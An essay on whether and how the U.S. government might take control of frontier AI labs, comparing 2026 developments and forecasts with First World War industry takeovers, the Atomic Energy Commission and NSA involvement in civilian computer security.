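In *AI 2027*, officials first plan to use the Defense Production Act in August 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it about 18 months earlier, on February 24, 2026, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The fictional officials want data centers from companies that have fallen behind, whereas Hegseth wanted a leading company to drop its limits on military use. Neither Aschenbrenner's forecast nor *AI 2027* includes a top lab refusing the Pentagon. The companies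 in these scenarios merge, cooperate or try to stay on good terms with the White House.

*AI 2027* also depicted China starting to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, with its best researchers gradually joining one company. The Cairo Review article, written that June, reported that Beijing was instead steering private companies through planning, procurement and computing power. It found no evidence that these companies were deeply involved in the military industry.

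Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up best, partly because it ruled out so little. Their thirteen sets of levers, which can be used in almost any combination, cover most of the options between leaving the labs alone and seizing them. Their claim that nationalization is a last resort is bolder, but events in 2026 have not tested it, because no crisis has been bad enough to exhaust the lighter measures.

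The Cairo Review article predicts a sequence of steps, which makes its forecast easier to get wrong. In this forecast, the government would first demand information, then attach conditions to training and release, and then build the labs into defense and intelligence work. A full takeover would follow only if there were a crisis or these steps failed. The steps are already happening out of order, because Anthropic's model Claude was running in classified systems before anyone had settled who could inspect or delay a new release. The article's list of what could push Washington further is probably more useful: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

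Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merger still has two years to come true. A congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024, but the government has not started one.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Ownership did become a political issue in 2026, though mainly because of money and jobs. On June 2, the day Trump signed the testing order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that these companies had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and owed the public a share of the wealth.

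Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion. An independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, and every American would receive an annual dividend. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

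Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already privately suggested a government stake to administration officials and had proposed a public wealth fund in April. On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership". The Cato Institute estimated that the administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies.

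The government's stake in Intel is small, but the half of voting shares proposed in Sanders's bill would come close to control, which a civilian commission would exercise. Cheng and Katzke had listed shareholdings and special taxes among the levers a government could use, but they expected security to be the main reason for using them.

Lichtenberg wonders whether a government stake would amount to a bailout, since OpenAI's internal documents project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers do rescue the industry, they should own it. But Sanders's office says in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses rather than the government. That is only partly true, because the public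 would pay nothing for its shares, but they would still lose value along with everyone else's. A government that relied on AI dividends would also have a reason to regulate the companies gently.

### What a full takeover would meet

The first obstacle is compensation. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without paying for it, and a writer at the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that Sanders's plan would violate the clause. Paying the owners would resolve this objection, but by the bill's estimate a half stake in these companies is worth $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

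Companies already make this argument against much lighter measures. xAI claimed that a California law requiring some high-level disclosures took its trade secrets without compensation. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI appealed. A company could show a loss much more easily if the government had seized its model.

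The Defense Production Act does not settle the matter either, because, as the Institute for Law & AI commentary explains, its reach depends on exactly what officials demand. An order to supply a model the company already sells is fairly familiar, but an order to train a new one without the old one's refusals is more unusual, partly because, as jhallard points out, nobody can specify in advance exactly what training should produce.

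jhallard is more interested in what happens if the government wins in court anyway. In this thought experiment, officials force a lab to remove its model's refusals. A few senior researchers who can afford to quit do so, and others stop working late. Investors notice the political risk, and the lab struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on computing. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows it further. In the end the government controls a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

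Taking the computers and files would not avoid this, because much of a lab's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and a captured model can fall behind the frontier within a few months. Hiring a replacement team is also difficult. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each but still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

These difficulties apply mainly to a hostile takeover. The leaders in Aschenbrenner's forecast and in the second ending of *AI 2027* agree to merge, and researchers who would resign over a contract dispute might stay if they thought war was close. But after employees protest in *AI 2027*, the White House drops the idea of replacing OpenBrain's chief executive.

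The employees may not keep that power for long. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and jhallard expects the government's position to improve as the labs succeed. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one that depends on fifteen executives and largely automated research is more like a defense contractor, which Washington has decades of experience managing. The government could therefore wait to act until few employees are left to walk out.

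## Radio, railroads and telephones in the First World War

President Woodrow Wilson's administration took control of the private radio, railroad and telephone industries during the First World War. All three already had civilian regulators, with very different powers.

| Industry | Civilian regulation beforehand | Government control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Commerce Department licenses from 1912 | April 1917 to March 1920 | The Navy |
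| Railroads | Interstate Commerce Commission from 1887 | December 1917 to March 1920 | The Railroad Administration, a new civilian agency |
| Telephones and telegraphs | Light federal supervision from 1910, plus state commissions | August 1918 to July 1919 | The Post Office |

Only radio went to a military department, so the railroad and telephone takeovers are better evidence about emergency control in general than about control by security agencies.

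### The war clause in every radio license

In August 1912, the U.S. Congress passed the Radio Act, which required a federal license for most radio transmission across state lines. Each license recorded the station's owner, location, purpose and permitted wavelengths. It also had to provide that the president, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", could close the station or let any government department use it, "upon just compensation to the owners".

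In August 1914, well before the United States entered the war, Wilson told the Navy to censor international radio messages to protect American neutrality. American Marconi, the country's dominant radio company, disputed the order, and the Navy shut one of its Massachusetts stations for three and a half months. According to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*, the company went to court, lost, and reopened the station after agreeing to follow the Navy's rules.

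Two years later, officials from several departments drafted a bill that would have let the president take over stations in peacetime too. The radio industry attacked the draft at a meeting the Commerce Department arranged in November 1916, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Arthur Kennelly, a Harvard professor who led the Institute of Radio Engineers, warned that peacetime regulation could turn into confiscation. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to go further than the draft and have the government buy every commercial station within two years. In a statement of March 30, 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, he complained that the power to operate or close stations once war broke out "is not sufficient".

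A week later the country was at war, and the power granted in 1912 was enough. Wilson's order of April 6 (*Executive Order No. 2585* in the State Department's records) cited the Radio Act and left enforcement to the Navy. The Navy took over the stations it needed and closed the rest, including those of thousands of amateurs.

The license records helped but were far from complete. The Commerce Department already published an annual list of stations that included amateurs, according to the Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Service Bulletin* (1915). In Baltimore, however, the department's radio inspector asked the local radio club to report any receiving sets and unlicensed stations missing from his records. Newspapers had put the number of stations in the city at 80. Club members drove around with the inspectors, found equipment in attics and cellars, and helped close more than 235, according to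 the amateurs' magazine QST (1917). It is unknown how many of those were on the inspector's list. The club also heard that stations in and near Philadelphia were still operating, although the same licensing law applied there. In Buffalo, sheriff's deputies and local police did much of the work and had closed more than 300 stations by mid-April, according to *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio.

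The regulator's staff and authority were probably as useful to the Navy as its list. *War!* (QST, 1917) reprints a closing order with the letterhead of the Commerce Department's radio inspector and the signature block of a Navy lieutenant. Another Navy lieutenant, who commandeered an amateur's equipment for a naval station, was a former radio inspector. These cases are fairly good evidence for the ready-made tool objection, which critics now apply to AI testing bodies. Still, the Navy had its own radio operators and could have closed most stations without the Commerce Department, though perhaps more slowly.

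### Why the government took the railroads

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had been regulating railroads for thirty years by 1917. Congress created it to stop railroads from overcharging and favoring some customers over others. It was weak for much of those thirty years, partly because hostile courts kept overruling it. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, dates its real power over future rates to 1906, when Congress rewrote the law with President Theodore Roosevelt's support.

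War traffic then overwhelmed the railroads, and freight piled up because there were too few cars and locomotives to move it. The companies had some success in reducing the shortage on their own. The Southern Pacific estimated that loading cars more fully had cut its shortage in Oregon on one day from about 10,200 cars to 1,220. But competing companies had little reason to help each other. Clyde Aitchison, an ICC commissioner, explained in the Morning Oregonian's *Shippers Urged to Help Save Cars* (1917) that a railroad blocked by snow would keep its freight rather than give it to a competitor with open track. A single operator could send the freight by whichever route was clear.

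The ICC had proposed two remedies to Congress early that December. Financial History (2024) describes them as running the railroads as one organization, with most antitrust laws suspended, or putting them all under federal control. Wilson chose federal control.

FEE, a free-market foundation, blames the crisis on regulation, arguing that the government refused to let rates rise when it mattered, attacked attempts at coordination and made railroads a poor investment. The argument has some merit. Financial History also reports that the ICC tended to grant smaller rate increases than the companies wanted, and only after long delays. Years of low investment could explain part of the shortage of equipment.

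Low rates are a weaker explanation for the timing, though. The railroads' net operating income rose from $696 million in the year ending June 1915 to $1,064 million two years later. Higher rates also wouldn't have made a snowbound railroad hand its freight to a competitor. The government's restrictions on cooperation, including the 1887 law's ban on pooling traffic, probably did more direct damage than its rate decisions. Even without those restrictions, the government might have taken control of the railroads. Britain took control of its railways in August 1914, when it entered the war.

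Wilson's 1917 proclamation made Treasury Secretary William McAdoo the director general of the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Commission's orders stayed in force until McAdoo chose to override them. The commission did not resist, and offered McAdoo rooms in its building and the use of its "entire work and facilities". The government usually relied on an officer of each railroad to manage it day to day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, U.S*.

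Dixon judged the first year of federal operation necessary and on the whole a success, but found the second year unsatisfactory because everyone was waiting to learn what would come next.

### The telephone and telegraph takeover

Congress had put interstate telephone and telegraph companies under the ICC in 1910, but the commission did little with this power, and state commissions handled most local rates. Wilson's railroad proclamation had already covered the railroads' own telegraph and telephone lines. In July 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, Congress gave him power over the other telephone and telegraph lines through Public Resolution No. 38, which a Government Printing Office collection of communications laws dates to July 16. He used this power from August 1.

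Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph lines, now ran them. The Post Office controlled them for twelve months, mostly after the armistice of November 1918. Burleson raised rates, and when South Dakota tried to block the increases, the Supreme Court ruled in June 1919 that federal control overrode the state's rates. State regulation therefore gave customers little protection during the takeover.

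### Who wanted to keep control

Some officials wanted to make each takeover permanent, and Daniels was the most persistent. During the war the Navy bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and American Marconi's coastal stations, and persuaded the government's Shipping Board to buy the radio equipment on American merchant ships. After the armistice Daniels asked Congress to pass a law keeping radio under the Navy. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of using public money to buy what the committee had already refused to buy.

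The House committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919. Howeth attributes this largely to the Republican victory in the 1918 elections and lobbying by American Marconi and its allies. But the new Congress had not yet taken office, so Democrats on the old committee must also have voted against Daniels. He tried again in July, asking for Navy monopolies over ship-to-shore and international radio, but got neither. According to the ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, amateurs were back on the air in November 1919. The companies got their stations back in March 1920.

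By then, most other Navy officials had turned instead to helping create a strong American radio company. They worried mainly that American Marconi's British parent would dominate radio after the war. General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America in 1919, and it took over American Marconi's business. The Navy got much of what it wanted without running the industry.

McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control of the railroads for five years, which he said would allow a fair test. The railroad unions supported the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railroads and the public, managers and workers would run them together. Congress rejected both proposals. By 1919 government operation meant higher rates and a large deficit, which could no longer be justified as wartime necessities.

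One reader of the administration's first railroad bill predicted that the government would never give the railroads back. Congress set a limit from the start, in the Federal Control Act of March 1918, which allowed federal control during the war and for at most twenty-one months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. Congress also declared that the act was emergency legislation and did not settle future policy. The Senate had still not ratified a treaty when control ended in March 1920, so the twenty-one months had not begun. Without the political will to return the railroads, the deadline could have allowed federal control to continue for years.

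In July 1919 Congress ordered the government to return the telephone and telegraph lines to their owners at the end of that month, sooner than the railroads. Burleson did not get the public ownership he had hoped for.

### Testing Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government has grown through a ratchet. The state gains power during a crisis and loses much of it afterward, but it does not return to its earlier path, because laws, agencies and interest groups survive and people get used to things they once found objectionable. Higgs cares more about the range of decisions that government controls than about its budget. Leicht's forecast of how security agencies will gain control of AI follows a similar pattern.

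The railroads fit the thesis best. Gordon explains in *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act 41 Stat. 456 (1920)* that the 1920 law returning the railroads to their owners gave the ICC power to set minimum rates, oversee the companies' finances and regulate mergers. The law also required the commission to set rates that would give the railroads a fair return. Dixon points out that people had advocated many of these changes for years without success, until the war overcame the country's lethargy. So the crisis probably did leave more regulation in place, but the existing civilian commission administered most of it, and some of it helped the companies.

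The evidence from radio is mixed. The Navy lost its monopoly, but in 1920 Congress let it carry private commercial messages for two years where companies did not offer adequate service. Congress kept extending this permission and made it permanent in 1927. The emergency clause was also broadened, and now lets the president act on a "threat of war", another national emergency or a need to preserve neutrality, none of which appeared in the 1912 version. Higgs could count this as a ratchet, although the spread of broadcasting in the 1920s would have brought more regulation anyway.

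Telephones and telegraphs fit the pattern least well. Private companies ran them again within a year, and the president's power to seize them lapsed. During the Second World War, a report to the U.S. Congress noted that this power was gone and proposed a new one. But the report also reprinted the 1918 resolution in an appendix, which gives some support to Higgs's view that a crisis leaves behind precedents as well as agencies.

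### What the earlier regulation changed

Regulation did not prevent any of these takeovers, which is evidence against a strong form of the claim that regulation prevents national-security control. The evidence is limited because all three industries had some regulation, so there is no unregulated industry to compare them with, and all three takeovers happened during a declared war.

Earlier regulation shaped the legal basis for a takeover most in radio, where the licensing law already let the president seize stations in wartime, so Wilson could act on the day the United States entered the war. He took over the railroads under a 1916 Army spending law that had nothing to do with the Interstate Commerce Commission, and he needed a new resolution from Congress to take over the telephone and telegraph lines. Including a seizure power in a regulatory law can make a takeover faster, but omitting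 it wouldn't have stopped Congress from granting that power in another law.

The effect on compensation is clearer. The Constitution already required the government to pay, but someone still had to calculate how much. The U.S. Congress based each railroad's maximum annual payment on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, which the ICC calculated from reports the railroads already filed. If a company and the president couldn't agree, the ICC appointed referees, and either side could then go to the Court of Claims. The telephone and telegraph companies had less protection. The president set their payment, and a company that objected got 75% of it and had to sue for the rest.

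Railroad shares jumped the day after the proclamation, even though the guarantee of about $918 million a year was some 14% less than the railroads had earned in the latest year. Shareholders apparently preferred a lower but certain income to another year like 1917.

Regulation had less influence on when the industries returned to private control. Congress could put the railroads back under a commission that knew them well, and it spent months deciding what new powers to give it. The telephone and telegraph companies had much weaker federal regulation, and they returned to private control seven months before the railroads.

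## Atomic energy: a civilian agency with military secrecy, 1945 to 1954

In 1945, Congress had to decide who would run the uranium and plutonium plants and the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in peacetime. The Army had built them in secret under the Manhattan Project. Congress could not return them to private owners, as it had returned the railroads and telephone lines after the First World War, because there was no private atomic industry. It chose a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, but gave it a harsher secrecy law than the Army had wanted.

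Military control came first, so this case can't show whether early civilian regulation prevents a takeover by security agencies. It is more useful for judging how much civilian control matters once a technology's main purpose is military.

### The War Department's bill

Two War Department lawyers drafted an atomic energy law in the summer of 1945, before the public knew the bomb existed. An early version reserved four of the nine seats on a governing commission for the armed forces. The bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on October 3 proposed part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator. It allowed both the administrator and the deputy to be serving officers, and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking the security rules.

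The historian Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, assumed Congress would more or less accept the Army's recommendations. That fits the premise that officials use the plans they already have. But Groves doesn't seem to have wanted permanent Army rule. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, he and other policymakers expected a largely civilian commission to take over the project.

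Some of the project's most famous scientists went along with the bill, including Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were furious. They disliked the penalties and suspected that officers would dominate the part-time commissioners. Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who helped them, objected that the bill would have the government decide how scientists could best do research, according to the Nuclear Museum. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown because they were convinced that nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error.

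The Army had a head start because it had a plan ready, but the scientists were good lobbyists. By the end of 1945 the bill had lost its support in Congress, and President Harry Truman had abandoned it too.

### McMahon's bill and the Canadian spies

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival to the Army's bill on December 20, 1945. It provided for five full-time commissioners, none of them serving military officers. Wellerstein notes that the original version had no secrecy provisions. McMahon presented the choice as civilian or military control, which was very effective but a little unfair to the Army's bill.

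In February 1946, the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Canada arrested 22 people. According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the story himself. He wasn't especially worried about the ring, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. McMahon called a closed session, where Groves told senators about Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given Soviet agents some of the project's secrets.

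In securitization theory's terms, Congress had rejected one securitizing move in the autumn and accepted much of another in the spring. Espionage was a real danger, and that December an Army codebreaker found a list of Los Alamos scientists in a 1944 Soviet cable, although the public did not learn of this for years. But the spies had got through the Army's wartime secrecy, so their success was a poor argument for simply continuing it.

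Senators changed McMahon's bill a great deal in committee that April. They renamed the section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, won an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult this committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee's members disliked one of the commission's decisions, they could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could appeal to the president.

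The House went further, requiring the FBI to investigate everyone with access to atomic secrets and making death the maximum penalty for betraying them. Both changes survived in the final law. The House also wanted one military member on the commission, but TIME reported that senators led by Vandenberg, who had given the military a formal voice, insisted on five civilians and won.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Act signed August 1, 1946 |
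|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Role of the armed forces | Officers could hold the top two staff jobs | No serving officers as commissioners | No serving officers as commissioners, but a liaison committee with a right of appeal and an officer in charge of the weapons division |
| Secrecy | The commission would write the rules | No provisions | Atomic information secret by law until the commission released it |

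The scientists did not fight the April changes as they had fought the Army's bill. Wellerstein explains that their movement had lost momentum, and by then they just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge.

### Restricted data

The 1946 Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and using that material to generate power. Normally an official decides whether a document is secret, but the Act made the whole subject secret from the start, and the commission could only decide what to release. Wellerstein's later book *Restricted Data*, which Physics World quotes, points out that people could read this to mean that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", no matter who discovers it or where.

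The Army's May-Johnson bill would have been milder in this respect. Wellerstein says it assumed that the commission would classify documents much as the Army and Navy did, backed by the existing espionage laws. The drafters of the 1946 Act wanted the commission to be able to enforce secrecy without having unlimited power to make things secret, but they ended up with something "much worse than May-Johnson". McMahon defended the contradiction between the law's provisions for openness and secrecy by arguing that it would lead to rational discussion.

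Congress also made the government the only legal owner of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their material. The government revoked existing patents of this kind, though their holders could claim compensation. The bill therefore nationalized atomic energy under civilian control, with the support of the scientists who had feared nationalization.

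Wartime secrecy misled the legislators who wrote the Act's restrictions on sharing information. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed during the war to share atomic information, but the Senate had never seen the agreement. The Act cut Britain off from American atomic information, and Britain built its own bomb. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement.

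### A commission that made weapons

At its first meeting, in November 1946, the commission adopted the Manhattan Project's rules for releasing information. On January 1, 1947, it took over the Army's plants and many of its people. The ready-made tool objection applies in reverse here, because the civilian agency inherited its tools from the military.

David Lilienthal, the first chairman, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and hoped for a fairly liberal approach to atomic energy. But the commission's scientific advisers soon concluded that its main job was to supply atomic weapons. Oppenheimer, who chaired them, later testified that they had done so without debate and with some melancholy.

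*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the commission's official history of 1947 to 1952, describes an "inexorable shift" from hopes for the peaceful atom to the demands of national security. This judgment is more believable because the commission, which employed both historians, had every reason to prefer a happier story. By the end of 1952 the commission had a dozen experimental or research reactors and an arsenal that had grown from 13 warheads in 1947 to 841, according to figures the government later declassified.

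Hewlett and Duncan had full access to the commission's files but could not print numbers like these because weapons requirements were classified. They also had to invent a name, the "New Super", for one version of the hydrogen bomb because its real name was still secret two decades later.

The dispute over the hydrogen bomb was the best test of the commission's independence. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build the much more powerful weapon, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Military officials and their allies in Congress pressed for the program, and Truman sided with them on January 31, 1950. Lilienthal left soon afterward. The Korean War then led the commission to build new plants and, in 1952, to open a second weapons laboratory.

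The Berlin blockade, the Soviet test and the war in Korea would have pushed any American agency toward weapons, so the liaison committee and the secrecy clause were not solely to blame. The commission's civilian status let some people object from inside the government, but it did not give them the power to make the final decision.

### Loyalty files and the joint committee

The commission also investigated its workers on a large scale. The 1946 Act required FBI checks on everyone who handled restricted data, whether they designed bombs or studied reactors, and the commission decided who got a clearance.

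Even the commissioners came under suspicion. In 1947 the Senate took almost four months to confirm Lilienthal and his colleagues, amid charges of Communist subversion. Hewlett and Duncan also recount how Lilienthal came to read the FBI's secret report on Oppenheimer. The commission kept Oppenheimer as its adviser for years, but in 1954, under a different chairman, it voted four to one to deny him access to secrets. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been among the original charges, though the majority cited his character and associations in its opinion. Civilian officials made that decision under procedures that Congress had ordered.

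Some scientists thought the commission was timid from the start. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote Lilienthal an angry letter, which Hewlett and Duncan quote. He blamed the commission's failings on its reluctance to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

Congress oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Unlike any other permanent joint committee in modern times, it could write legislation as well as hold hearings. The Act required the commission to keep it fully informed. This scrutiny was unusually strong by standard measures of accountability, but much of it took place in secret, so voters had to trust the committee's members, and few other legislators knew enough to challenge them.

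The committee also used its power mostly to push for more weapons. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper led an investigation into alleged mismanagement at the commission. Members pressed for the hydrogen bomb that winter, and in the summer of 1951 Congress and the military demanded more weapons production. Leicht hopes that civilian agencies will help Congress correct mistakes over AI, but that depends on what Congress regards as a mistake. The joint committee had a great deal of information, and it usually thought the mistake was having too few bombs.

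### Who held the bombs

Civilian control did achieve something important in its early years by keeping almost all the bombs out of military hands. Atomic Archive notes that Groves had objected to civilian custody while the bill was before Congress. The armed forces kept trying to reverse civilian custody.

On July 21, 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, military leaders and the commissioners met Truman at the White House. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948) records their arguments. The military said that the people who would have to use the bomb needed to be familiar with it, and that a single command should control it. Lilienthal answered that the bomb's diplomatic consequences made it different from other weapons, and that the commission could look after and improve it more efficiently. Truman said that responsibility for using the bomb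 was his and that he meant to keep it. He did not decide at the meeting, but turned the military down later that month.

Civilian custody of the bombs did not last. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine bombs to the Air Force, and officials worked out a new formula for custody in 1952. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission held nearly the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military came to hold nearly every weapon from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward. Officers still needed the president's authority to use one, either directly or by delegation.

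None of these transfers required a new law. The 1946 Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time", so civilian custody depended on who was president. But the military still had to ask, and the civilian official in charge of the bombs could argue against a transfer. This is modest evidence for the softening claim. Truman might have refused anyway, but the Act gave a president who wanted to refuse a legal basis for doing so and the backing of a civilian agency.

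### The opening to industry

The 1946 Act made almost no provision for private companies. Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the commission proposed amendments in 1953. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on August 30, let companies build and own reactors under licenses from the commission. It kept the restricted data category and left the provisions on making weapons and transferring them to the military largely unchanged.

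Companies were slow to take up the offer. Several accidents at research reactors had frightened them, so in 1957 Congress limited what they would have to pay after a nuclear accident. The commission now had to both promote the industry and regulate it. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the commission's rules, including those on radiation protection, were too weak.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate energy agency. The United States then had a nuclear regulator that did not also build weapons, about 28 years after civilians had taken over from the Army.

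### How far the comparison with AI holds

The state developed the atomic bomb in secret for its own use, whereas private companies developed modern AI and sell it to almost anyone. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that this difference is a common objection to the comparison. Critics also point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

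The difference in ownership probably matters most for predicting a takeover. In 1946 Congress could create a state monopoly without closing any businesses. It had hardly anyone to compensate apart from some inventors, and the public did not yet rely on the product. A similar law for frontier models would affect the owners, customers and employees who make nationalizing an AI lab so difficult.

The number of customers also affects what happens to an agency after Congress creates it. The Atomic Energy Commission made its most important product for the armed forces, which had a committee to press their case. A civilian AI agency would also hear from hospitals, banks and software companies, which would complain if it served only the Pentagon. That should slow a drift toward military priorities, though it could still happen. If the most capable models went mainly to security agencies, the AI agency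 would be in much the same position as Lilienthal's commission.

Hatz thinks the critics expect too much similarity. Nuclear history can supply useful concepts, make ambitious proposals seem less absurd, and warn people what to avoid. Even learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Anyone who expects a government AGI project because there was a Manhattan Project, as Aschenbrenner partly does, needs the two situations to be alike in the ways that lead governments to act.

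Hatz also reports the objection that the bomb is just one case, and that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Under the May-Johnson bill, the Army might have built a similar arsenal with looser secrecy rules and taken custody of the bombs several years earlier.

Restricted data is an example of a warning that depends on how AI differs from atomic energy. Wellerstein says the drafters of the 1946 law were not thinking about privately produced atomic information, because the government had in effect already nationalized the field. Within a decade that was no longer true. In 1979 the activist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, used public sources to work out what he took to be the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing his article, but the government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums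 of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether something Morland could discover this way had really been a secret. A "born secret" rule for AI would raise that problem immediately, because private companies and university researchers would already hold so much of the knowledge it covered.

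## Computer security: a civilian standards agency and the NSA, 1984 to 2014

Cryptography, the science of codes, was once largely secret government work. By the 1980s, banks relied on it and university researchers published papers about it. The NSA wanted more control over how civilians used it. Congress responded with a law that put a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of protecting the government's unclassified computers. The bureau became NIST in 1988 and now houses CAISI, so its history is a useful test of whether a statute can keep a security agency out of a civilian field.

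The bureau had been setting computer standards for federal agencies since 1965, according to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). In 1977 the bureau published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data that IBM had designed and that banks around the world came to use. IBM had shortened the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, on the NSA's advice, and some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had built itself a hidden way in. A Senate committee's staff concluded in 1978 that the NSA had acted properly.

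### The 1984 directive

On September 17, 1984, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gave the NSA's director power to review and approve all standards for the security of government computers and communications. The bureau could still issue security standards, but only with the approval of a steering group led by the national security adviser. The directive covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss might harm national security. It also required officials to look for sensitive information in private hands and encourage companies to protect it.

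The White House directive put the NSA in charge despite nineteen years of civilian authority, and without a war to prompt it. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

But the government's computers were insecure. GAO surveyed 25 systems at civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to fraud, abuse or error, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that Congress later passed. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step.

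### Congress gives the job to civilians

Representative Dan Glickman objected to how the White House had made the policy, saying that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the 1965 law, complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything".

In October 1986 National Security Adviser John Poindexter issued a policy that defined sensitive information broadly enough to include economic, financial and agricultural data. Raymond Kammer, the bureau's deputy director, told Congress that it covered any data anyone would spend money on. The president of Mead Data Central, which ran the NEXIS news database, feared that the policy would restrict what his company could sell. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it in March 1987 after negotiating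 with the House committees.

Bankers had their own objections to the NSA's 1985 announcement that it would stop endorsing new DES products after 1987. The NSA planned to promote a classified method under its own control. The banks thought DES was still secure, had already paid for it, and could not use the classified replacement abroad.

General William Odom, the NSA's director, argued that the bill would make two agencies do the same work. Donald Latham of the Defense Department pointed out that the steering group consisted of cabinet-level civilians. But the committee below it had a Pentagon chairman, and defense and intelligence agencies held 12 of its 22 votes.

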